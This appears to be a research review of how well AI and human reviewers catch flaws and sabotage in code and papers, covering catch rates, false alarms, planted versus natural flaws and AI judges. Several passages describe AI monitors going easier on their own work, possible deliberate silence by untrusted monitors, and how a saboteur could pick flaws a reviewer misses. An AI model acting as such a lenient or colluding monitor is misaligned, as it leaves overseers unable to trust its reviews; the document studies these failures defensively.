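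When GPT-5 rated its own code changes in a new conversation, it ranked a correct change above an incorrect one in about 99% of pairs (AUROC 0.99). This fell to about 92% (AUROC 0.92) when the rating came as a follow-up question, and to about 89% (AUROC 0.89) when GPT-5 wrote and rated the change in one response. It fell because GPT-5's ratings of incorrect changes rose more than its ratings of correct ones in the original conversation.

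The effect was sometimes much larger for individual actions. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the conversation presented the leak as its own action. In one test of code review, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure change in the original conversation. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

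Telling the model who had written the code made little difference. Average ratings usually stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the instructions named the model itself, another model or nobody. Removing the author's name would therefore not solve this problem, but opening a new conversation largely would. Developers can easily do this, although it costs more because the reviewer has to process the material again.

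Tests on work the reviewer didn't write can miss the bias entirely. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code changes, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even if the conversation made the changes look like its own. A company that tests a monitor on a fixed set of planted flaws could therefore overestimate how often the monitor will catch flaws in code it wrote earlier in the same conversation.

### Did the reviewer miss the flaw or let it pass?

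A reviewer that flags 60 of 100 planted flaws may have noticed only those 60, or it may have noticed 90 and not reported 30. The catch rate is 60% either way, because testers can count only what the reviewer reports.

A reviewer can also notice a flaw but consider it too minor to report. Written comments help identify these cases, as they did in the Django experiment. Sonnet's many minor findings in Dong's study could be similar, but nobody checked whether they described the real defects. Dong did have two AI raters check the findings from one of Terra's readings, which covered nine of the 110 defective programs. The raters judged that five to seven of the nine identified the actual fault.

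Showing a model the same flaw in a new conversation can provide stronger evidence. If the model flags a flaw there that it missed in the original conversation, it was able to detect it. The results of Khullar and colleagues suggest that this happens, since GPT-5 separated its good and bad code almost perfectly when it saw the code in a new conversation. Lack of ability therefore can't explain all of its poorer ratings in the original conversation.

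Those ratings also don't show that the model meant to let bad code through. Khullar and colleagues think these models are very unlikely to be scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims of their own. They compare the bias to people's tendency to defend choices they have already made. Monitors can therefore act as if they were colluding with an author without intending to, so such behaviour is not decisive evidence of a hidden aim.

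Researchers also worry that a capable model might deliberately evade its monitor, or deliberately overlook flaws when it is the monitor. A catch rate can't rule this out. A catch shows that the reviewer could find that flaw, but a miss could come from inability, bias, an honest judgment that the flaw is minor, or a decision to stay silent. Even if the reviewer misses a flaw under all conditions, it may be unable to see the flaw or may be consistently withholding it.

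Researchers who use a trusted monitor accept its lack of skill so that they don't have to judge its intentions. With an untrusted monitor, they have to consider all of these explanations.

Planted flaws can help explain why an untrusted monitor misses problems. Testers could plant the same type of flaw in the model's own work and in other authors' work. Because the testers choose the flaw, it doesn't come from the model's own misunderstanding. If the model reliably catches the flaw in other authors' work but not in its own, lack of skill is unlikely to explain the misses. The test still couldn't show whether they were deliberate or came from an unintended bias.

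## How many false alarms does a given catch rate cost?

When flaws are rare, a reviewer can raise dozens of false alarms for each flaw caught. If one item in 500 is flawed, a reviewer who catches 70% of the flaws and wrongly flags 10% of the sound items raises about 71 false alarms per catch. Clearer instructions can lower that number. On scientific code, narrowing an AI auditor's task description cut its flags on correct programs by almost half and its catches by about a sixth. People tend to miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, but most of the evidence comes from searching images, not from reading code or papers.

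### The threshold curve

If the threshold is so high that the reviewer flags nothing, the catch rate and the false-positive rate are both zero. Both rise as the threshold falls, until the reviewer flags everything and both reach 100%. Plotting one rate against the other at every threshold gives a curve, and the AUROC is the area under it. For a reviewer who guesses, the curve is a diagonal line, because the two rates are always equal.

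Two reviewers can have the same AUROC but suit very different jobs. In this invented example, reviewer A gives half of the flawed items higher suspicion scores than any sound item, but can't tell the other half from sound items. Reviewer B gives flawed items the same range of scores as the higher-scoring half of the sound items.

| False-positive rate | Catch rate of reviewer A | Catch rate of reviewer B |
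|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 2% |
| 10% | 55% | 20% |
| 50% | 75% | 100% |

A and B both have an AUROC of 0.75. Someone who can follow up only a few flags should choose A, while someone willing to check half of the sound items should choose B, who will then find every flaw. This difference is visible in the catch rate at a fixed false-positive rate, but not in the AUROC.

Setting the false-positive rate to a chosen value can be hard with AI reviewers that sort problems into a few levels of severity instead of giving a score. None of the rules Dong tried on Claude Sonnet 4.6's reviews of short Python functions gave a false-positive rate between 3.3% and 34.0%. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate was 16.0%, so the two could not be compared at that rate.

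If any reported problem counted as a flag in a random 41% of the programs, and only serious problems counted in the rest, Sonnet would flag 16% of the correct programs and about 27% of the defective ones, close to Terra's 30%. So a difference in thresholds can explain most of the gap between Sonnet and Terra when only serious problems count. Dong mentions this kind of mixture but does not calculate it, and the estimate is rough because the underlying rates are uncertain.

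A better reviewer catches more flaws at the same false-positive rate. With four readings each, GPT-6 Astra, a more capable OpenAI model, caught 11.5 percentage points more of the defective programs than Terra did and flagged almost the same share of correct ones.

### When one item in 500 is sabotaged

Suppose a company reviews 10,000 items and 20 of them contain sabotage. The table shows the same reviewer at two thresholds. (The numbers are invented.)

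| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 70% | 40% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 1% |
| Sabotaged items caught | 14 | 8 |
| Sabotaged items missed | 6 | 12 |
| False alarms | 998 | about 100 |
| Precision | 1.4% | 7.4% |

Precision is low because the reviewer can raise false alarms on 9,980 sound items. If half the items were sabotaged, as in many tests, the same reviewer would have a precision of 88% at the low threshold and 98% at the high one. Precision measured on such a test is therefore a poor guide to precision in real work, where flaws may be much rarer.

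The high threshold is usually better if time for follow-up is limited. If each flag takes half an hour to check, a company with 54 hours available can check all 108 flags from the high threshold and find eight sabotaged items. The low threshold produces 1,012 flags, and checking 108 of them at random would turn up only one or two. But if the reviewer ranks the flags, staff can start with the most suspicious 108 and find the same eight. The low threshold then does no harm, because staff can stop when time runs out.

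The low threshold may be worth the extra work if a miss would do serious harm. It catches six more sabotaged items for about 900 more flags, or roughly 150 checks per extra catch. Its precision of 1.4%, or one catch per 72 checks, understates the work per extra catch because it includes the eight items that the high threshold would also have caught. At half an hour per check, each extra catch takes about 75 hours. That time is well spent on preventing a leak of a hospital's patient records, but not on preventing a misplaced button on a website.

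Even the low threshold misses six sabotaged items. If any of them could cause a disaster, the company needs a better reviewer or another safeguard.

### Why OpenAI accepts missed flaws

Trębacz and colleagues express the trade-off in OpenAI's code reviewer as a formula. They want comments for which this value is as high as possible:

chance the comment is right × cost saved − cost of checking − chance it is wrong × harm of a false alarm

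Suppose, again with invented numbers, that checking a comment takes ten minutes and a false alarm does as much harm as losing another 20. A comment about a bug that would waste two hours is then worth making only if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. For a bug that would waste 100 hours, a 0.5% chance is enough. Under the formula, precision matters more for ordinary bugs, but many false alarms can be worthwhile when the possible damage is large.

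By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI. At that volume, a one-point increase in the percentage of false positives could add almost 1,000 false alarms a day. The Northeastern experiment showed that programmers can ignore even correct warnings.

When OpenAI trains models to write code, it makes the opposite choice and accepts more false alarms to catch as many mistakes as possible. Its automated checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer of real code often has to work out what the programmer intended.

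Users can instruct the reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues tested to report only the most critical and certain problems, as many problems as possible, or something in between. OpenAI could adjust CriticGPT in a similar way, but a more thorough search also produced more invented bugs. More computing can improve the trade-off between catches and false alarms instead of only shifting it. When Trębacz and colleagues tested their reviewer on known problems, a small amount of computing was enough to catch a large share of the serious ones, and adding more mostly reduced false alarms.

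Someone looking for sabotage may want a lower threshold than OpenAI chose for everyday programming. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety. A very precise reviewer can still miss most of the flaws, but teams might be more tempted to trust its clean reviews because its comments are usually right.

### Narrowing the task

Dong's study of scientific code shows how much false alarms can depend on the description of the task. It used SciCode, a benchmark that splits research problems from 16 fields into steps and tests each step against scientists' numerical answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the programs. GPT-5.6 Terra then read 81 programs that failed the tests and 150 that passed, without seeing the tests.

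At first, the task description opened with the whole research problem, and Terra objected to some correct programs because they implemented only one step of it. Dong rewrote the description to say that this step was the work to be checked, and left the programs unchanged.

| Task description | Readings | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | 8 | 87.7% | 68.7% |
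| One step | 8 | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| One step | 1 | 61.7% | 19.8% |

Flags on correct programs clearly dropped, but the drop in catches is less certain, and one of Dong's statistical tests could not rule out chance (p = 0.0625).

Those lost catches were probably not worth much. Adding flags to a random 51% of the programs that Terra passed with the narrow description would bring the totals to 68.7% of correct programs, the same as with the broad description, and 86.7% of defective ones. The broad description caught 87.7% of defective programs, so its extra flags were hardly better than random flagging.

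Extra readings also added more false positives for a given gain in catch rate here than they did on short Python functions. Going from one reading to eight raised the catch rate by 11.1 points and the false-positive rate by 16.2, so the catch rate rose about 0.7 points for each added point of false positives. On the Python functions, it rose about 1.7 points.

A single reading with the narrow description had the lowest false-positive rate of the three, but even then most flags would be wrong if flaws were rare. If 20 of 10,000 programs were defective, it would catch about 12 of them and wrongly flag almost 2,000 others. Dong also cites an experiment by Chelate and Heuer (2026) in which AI reviewers caught almost all the flaws planted in statistical analyses but flagged 17–50% of the correct scripts. A catch rate near 100% can therefore come from a reviewer that flags too much correct work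 to be practical.

### False alarms on unaltered papers

Zubeldia and colleagues also gave their AI reviewers 15 papers from each field with no planted errors. An AI model picked out the definite criticisms in each review, and other models and automatic checks judged whether each criticism was right, false or ambiguous. The study's "false-positive rate" is the share of these criticisms that were clearly false, not the share of sound papers that a reviewer flagged, so it can't be used in the 10,000-item calculation.

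The table shows this share for each of three sets of instructions. The first figure in each cell is for astrophysics and the second is for machine learning.

| Reviewer | One sentence | Short instructions | Long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0% / 5.9% | 19.3% / 10.9% | 5.2% / 11.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.7% / 9.2% | 17.1% / 21.4% | 3.4% / 13.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.0% / 3.5% | 27.3% / 21.4% | 5.6% / 22.7% |
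| Claude Code | 7.4% / 7.4% | 16.7% / 12.0% | 3.5% / 6.8% |

Skepthical, the researchers' own system, had false-criticism rates of 2.8% in astrophysics (about three of 106 criticisms) and 4.0% in machine learning (about four of 99). The two small open-weight reviewers had the highest rates and caught almost none of the planted errors.

The short instructions mainly listed the four kinds of error to look for, while the long ones also explained how to check for them. In astrophysics, Claude Opus 4.7 caught about the same share of planted errors with the short instructions (52.5%) as with the long ones (53.3%), but the long ones cut its share of false criticisms from 19.3% to 5.2%. GPT-5.5 also made fewer false criticisms with the long instructions, but its catch rate fell from 68.9% to 61.3%.

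Mathematics produced the most false alarms, accounting for half of all false positives in both astrophysics and machine learning. Across the leading systems, 30% of the criticisms about mathematics were false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers, compared with 3% of the criticisms about general issues. GPT-5.5 with the long instructions caught 91% of the planted mathematical errors in machine learning papers, so a reviewer can raise the most false alarms about the same type of error it catches most often.

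The share of criticisms that are false can rise even when the number of false alarms falls. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 made 12 false criticisms out of 131 with the one-sentence prompt and nine out of 69 with the long one. The rate rose from 9.2% to 13.0% because the number of correct or ambiguous criticisms fell by a larger proportion. GPT-5.5's catch rate also rose, from 63.9% to 81.1%, so the long prompt would have been better for someone who wanted to find errors and spend little time on false alarms.

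The judging was also less reliable than for planted errors. The correlations between AI judges' verdicts were only 0.32 to 0.58 on whether a criticism about general issues was valid, compared with at least 0.90 on whether a review had caught a planted error. No person checked the AI judges' verdicts on false positives. Criticisms about mathematics went through the same checking software that Skepthical uses, which could have favoured Skepthical.

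### When a false alarm is a real defect

A flag on a supposedly sound item can be correct. In Dong's study of reported results, the auditor flagged 12 supposedly sound packages, and eight of those flags were correct. Excluding those eight packages lowers the false-positive rate from 16% to 6% (4 of 66).

The auditor also exposed mistakes in the test materials during trial runs. In the results study, it correctly objected that no file performed the run described in the report. In the data study, a table and its description used different names for the same column. Dong corrected these mistakes before the main tests. Some of the 68.7% in the scientific-code study also came from the task description rather than poor judgment by the auditor.

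Flags on sound items turned out to be right less often in the short Python functions. Dong had Terra reread the 150 correct programs, and it flagged 20. Another model extracted the specific inputs mentioned in Terra's comments, and Dong ran each flagged program and the benchmark's own solution on them. The outputs differed for two programs and matched for nine, and the other nine comments gave no usable input. The test showed little sign of hidden defects, though a match doesn't prove that the comment was wrong.

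Testers can avoid overstating false alarms by reading every flag on supposedly sound items, or a random sample if there are too many flags. They also have to decide what counts as a useful flag. A programmer would want to know about an accidental bug, but an investigator looking for sabotage would have to spend time ruling it out.

### Do people miss more flaws when flaws are rare?

In experiments where people search images, they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that making targets rarer, with nothing else changed, has raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% or more. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of the bags contained a target as when 50% did.

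Experience doesn't prevent the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence of it in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, which is close to the rate of sabotage in the 10,000-item example.

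Caruso and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to a higher threshold: people who rarely see a target demand more evidence before reporting one, so they miss more and usually raise fewer false alarms. Their ability to tell targets from other objects changes much less. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, after testing 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of trials. If people's attention has drifted, encouraging them to report weaker suspicions won't help, because they have none to report.

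Few attempts to stop people from missing rare targets have worked well. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven, including slowing people's responses and adding a second searcher. The only one that improved detection was inserting short periods in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly, but this also increased false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards improved detection of rare targets, though rarity influenced people's searches more than reward did.

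It is uncertain how far these results apply to reviewing code or papers, partly because the effect can depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which it was stronger, or appeared only, when people learned after each trial whether they were right. People who are repeatedly told that there was nothing to find learn that targets are rare. Without feedback, people sorting items into categories sometimes show the opposite effect and start counting more items as examples of the rare category.

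Code reviewers may never learn about a flaw they missed, but an author who disagrees with a comment will probably tell them straight away. This could make reviewers reluctant to raise weak suspicions, although none of these experiments tested it. People in many search experiments also have only seconds to look at an image, while a code reviewer may spend an hour following how one part of a program affects another. We therefore can't assume that rarity also makes code reviewers miss four times as many flaws.

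People face a similar threshold trade-off when judging text. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, participants chose to trash 66% of phishing emails and 22% of genuine ones. Those better at spotting phishing tended to be worse at recognising genuine email (r = −0.29). The experiment did not test whether rarer phishing would have led to more misses.

If rarity does affect reviewers, some of the human catch rates are higher than they would be in everyday work. Everyone in the BMJ and spreadsheet experiments reviewed flawed material, and the spreadsheet inspectors knew they were looking for errors. The bias is probably smaller for the programmers who received no security instruction, because they had no special reason to expect a vulnerability. It should also be smaller for an AI model that reads each item in a new conversation, because it doesn't see a long run of sound items first.

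## Do planted flaws tell us how sabotage would fare?

Planted flaws give only a rough idea of how sabotage would fare. The catch rate depends on who made the flaws and which ones they kept, as well as on the reviewer. In two studies that tested both natural and planted flaws, AI reviewers caught a smaller share of the natural ones, but OpenAI found that people had more trouble with its planted bugs than with natural ones. Sabotage could be harder to catch than either, because a saboteur can choose the kind of flaw a reviewer tends to miss. But in real work, people have later chances to find it.

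### How testers set the difficulty

Litvak discarded his first set of errors because the models caught nearly all of them. If he had kept that set, the same system that scored 71% might have scored close to 100%. The rule for keeping CriticGPT's bugs also lowered the AI critics' catch rates, because it favoured bugs that a critic sometimes missed. OpenAI twice updated the critic it used to apply this rule while it was collecting bugs, so a bug that qualified early might not have qualified later.

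A reviewer's catch rate also depends on the mix of flaws. The best reviewer tested by Nguyen and colleagues caught 85% of errors in experimental design or analysis but only 47% of small changes to equations. It would catch 81% of the errors in a test with nine design or analysis errors for every equation error, and 51% in a test with the opposite mix. Litvak spread his errors evenly across categories, but he points out that nobody knows how common each category is in real papers.

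Wrong labels can also distort the result. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 AI models whether code describing computer chips met its specification. Each of the 120 designs had a correct and a buggy version, and a simulator had confirmed which was which. But six of the "buggy" versions turned out to do the same thing as the correct ones and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half of the bugs the models appeared to miss. After Mahmud removed them, 11 of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs.

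### Planted flaws compared with natural ones

| Study | Catch rate for natural flaws | Catch rate for planted flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Baumgärtner and Gurevych, average of the eight best models | 39.9% | 52.5% |
| Mahmud, 12 models on the same 42 designs | 94.4% | 98.2% |
| McAleese and colleagues, human reviewers | Higher (shown only in a chart) | Lower |

In Baumgärtner and Gurevych's study of mismatches between papers and code, GPT-5 wrote the planted mismatches. Its catch rate was 29 percentage points higher on those than on the real ones. The average gap was 23 points for the three GPT-5 models among the best eight, and seven points for the other five. A model may find flaws easier to spot when it or a closely related model wrote them.

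The hardest mismatches, in which the paper leaves out an important step, also made up 12% of the planted mismatches but 32% of the real ones. This explains little of the difference, since reweighting the eight models' catch rates to match the real mix lowers their average by only about two points.

The planted mismatches were much more useful for ranking models. Models that caught more of the planted mismatches usually caught more of the real ones too, with a correlation of 0.94 between the two catch rates across all 22 models. Baumgärtner and Gurevych therefore recommend using the planted set to compare models and the real set to judge how good they are.

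Mahmud's comparison is cleaner because the natural and planted bugs were in the same 42 designs. The natural bugs were mistakes that AI models had made when writing the code, and each planted bug changed a single operator. The reviewing models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. The catch rates differ by only four points, but three times as many natural bugs got through. The reviewing models wrongly rejected about the same share of correct designs in both tests (21% and 22%), so a change in how readily they rejected designs can't explain the difference. Mahmud suggests that a changed operator is visible in one place, while a model's own mistake is in code it generated to look right.

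*Bigger Isn't Always Better* reports a far larger difference in code review, where the F1 score fell from 0.847 to 0.066 on real bugs alone. F1 also depends on false alarms, so this doesn't show how far the catch rate fell. The study also reports an impossible result for combined models, which is another reason not to rely on the figure.

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found the opposite, measuring how often raters judged human reviews comprehensive. The difference probably comes from how each study got its flaws. A person had already noticed OpenAI's natural bugs, and its contractors had worked to make the planted ones subtle. Automated tests, not readers, had exposed most of Mahmud's natural bugs, and the planted ones were very simple. Planted flaws can therefore be easier or harder to catch than natural ones, depending on how much effort went into planting them.

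### What natural errors in papers look like

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published AI papers. It flagged an average of 4.7 errors per paper, and at least one in 99% of the papers. Of the flagged errors, 54% were in mathematics, 31% in the text, 9% in tables or figures and 5% in cross-references. People checked 316 of the flags and confirmed 263 (83%).

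Most of the errors were minor. One paper, for example, gave the length of a calculation as 500 steps in the text and 1,000 in a table. But in another, a mistake in probability theory invalidated three of the four main theoretical results.

These are only the errors the checker found. To estimate how many it missed, the researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five papers they had helped write. The checker caught 60% of them, ranging from 54% for cross-references to 67% for mathematics. Litvak's proposed correction, which assumes more undiscovered errors of the types reviewers often miss, would lower the share of errors that are mathematical from 54% to about 50%. If planted and natural errors of the same type are equally hard to find, the checker's uneven skill therefore has little effect on the estimated mix of error types. But Bianchi and colleagues told the checker to ignore experimental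 design, so their results don't measure how common weak designs are.

A saboteur has no reason to copy this mix. Natural errors matter in a search for sabotage mainly because they are so common. If nearly every paper contains mistakes, finding one is very weak evidence that the author meant to mislead.

### Why sabotage could be harder to catch

An average catch rate is a good guide to sabotage only if the saboteur chooses flaws without regard to the reviewer's strengths. A saboteur who knows the reviewer's weaknesses can choose flaws the reviewer is likely to miss. For the reviewer that caught 85% of one type of error and 47% of another, 47% is the better guide if either type would serve the saboteur's purpose. In Litvak's test, every system missed the same seven errors, so even a pooled catch rate of 93% could be falsely reassuring if a saboteur chose errors like those.

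Testers, unlike saboteurs, also need flaws they can describe and verify, which tends to keep the flaws small and self-contained. GPT-5's planted mismatches nearly always affected a single file and changed only a few lines. McAleese and colleagues say that complex bugs in real programs can be spread over many lines, and that they did not test such bugs.

Planting a flaw in someone else's work can also leave traces. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), a benchmark of vulnerabilities planted in existing code, warns that an edit may cause a sudden change of style that a model can detect. If the saboteur wrote the whole program, there may be no such change.

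### Why sabotage could be easier to catch

Most tests give the reviewer one attempt and count the misses. In real work, someone may rerun the program, ask the author to explain a result or notice months later that a prediction was wrong. Rerunning the programs exposed all but four of the 74 faults in Dong's study of reported results. Asking the author is less dependable, since one developer in the Northeastern experiment accepted the sabotage after hearing the agent's explanation.

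A saboteur who has to succeed repeatedly is also more likely to be caught. If a reviewer catches each flaw 20% of the time and the results are independent, the chance of catching at least one of ten is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). One catch could lead people to recheck everything else by the same author. But if all ten flaws are of a type the reviewer cannot detect, the chance is zero.

Sabotage also has to do some damage, which rules out many of the flaws that lower benchmark scores. People who inspected 35 of the errors planted in the AAAI test agreed that nine were too minor to mention. In the benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues, almost every system caught more of the severe errors than of the subtle ones. But severe flaws can still be hard to catch. OpenAI's planted bugs were both more severe and harder for people to spot.

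None of the studies measured these effects together, so we can't add them up to correct a measured catch rate for sabotage. A low catch rate on simple planted flaws is strong evidence that a reviewer would also miss sabotage, but a high rate is much weaker evidence that the reviewer would catch it.

### When reviewers expect a flaw

Both programmers and AI reviewers caught more flaws when someone told them what to look for, and in some tests reviewers get a lot of this help. For example, Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave the reviewing models the same definition of a mismatch that GPT-5 had used to create the planted ones.

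Whether this makes a rate misleading depends on how people will use the reviewer. An investigator who already suspects sabotage would give similar instructions, so the higher rate applies. That rate would mislead a company that asks for an ordinary review of every change, so the lower rate is better there.

Small changes to the form of the answer can also affect accuracy. Mahmud first asked the models for a verdict followed by a reason. In 15 cases, a model gave its verdict, worked through the logic and then contradicted itself. Requiring the reason first raised the accuracy of three of the weaker models by an average of eight points. Telling them to trace the logic step by step didn't help if the verdict still came first. With both changes, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected correct code less often.

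### How reliable are AI judges?

Zubeldia and colleagues used three AI judges to decide whether a review had caught a planted error, and the judges were unanimous in 93.5% of 4,084 decisions. A person checked the decisions for one paper and agreed with 127 of 132 (96%). That is encouraging, but we can't tell from one paper whether the judges were equally reliable on the other 29.

Agreement between AI judges doesn't prove that they are right. Baumgärtner and Gurevych compared 1,039 judgments with their own, and GPT-OSS 20B, their chosen judge, had an F1 score of 87.5%. Another model, Qwen3 32B, agreed closely with GPT-OSS but scored only 70.0% against the researchers' judgments. They used F1 because only 143 of the comments really matched a listed mismatch, so a judge that rejected every comment would have been right 86% of the time.

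A judge's mistakes can lower a strong reviewer's score and raise a weak one's. In an invented example, a judge recognises 90% of real catches and wrongly credits the reviewer with 5% of the flaws it missed. A reviewer that caught 90 of 100 flaws would score about 82, and one that caught five would score about nine, almost twice its true score.

The scoring rule also determines what the judge has to decide. Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of Mahmud's buggy designs buggy but correctly explained the bug in only 41%. Across all 12 models, AI judges decided that 94% of the correct "buggy" verdicts named the real defect. A person checked every explanation the judges rejected, but the paper doesn't describe a similar check of those they accepted, so the 94% could be too high.

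It is harder to agree on how serious an error is than on whether it exists. People confirmed 263 errors for Bianchi and colleagues. They classified 86 of these as substantive and the checker classified 76 as substantive, but only 62 were on both lists. A catch rate for "serious errors" therefore depends on who decides what is serious. McAleese and colleagues found that human scorers agreed more about whether a review mentioned a specific bug than about whether it contained trivial complaints.

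### What a study needs to report

Readers can reuse a catch rate only if they can tell how closely the test resembles their own situation. They need to know where the flaws came from and how the testers selected them, including any flaws discarded as too easy. They also need to know the reviewer's instructions, time and tools, as well as the rule for scoring a catch and the false-positive rate. For an AI reviewer, time includes its reasoning effort and how many times it read the material. Litvak also gives the date of each run, because some companies update a model without changing its name.

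The table applies this list to two of the studies.

| What to report | GPT-5.5 in the test by Zubeldia and colleagues | The checker built by Bianchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the flaws | AI models altered 30 recent papers | The researchers altered five of their own papers |
| Selection | Errors that passed an automatic check, at three levels of severity | 90 errors covering four types and a range of difficulty |
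| Instructions | One sentence or 978 lines | Report only objective mistakes |
| Time | One call to the model | Medium reasoning effort, average of three runs |
| Tools | None | No search tool |
| Scoring | Three AI judges, with a human check on one paper | People read the checker's reports |
| False alarms | 3–13% of definite criticisms on unaltered papers, depending on field and instructions | 53 of 316 flags (17%) on 60 other papers |

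Neither study gives a false-positive rate in the usual sense, which would be hard to measure because almost no papers are free of errors. The number of false flags per paper is more useful for planning how much checking to do. Bianchi and colleagues' checker raised 53 false flags in 60 papers, or just under one per paper.
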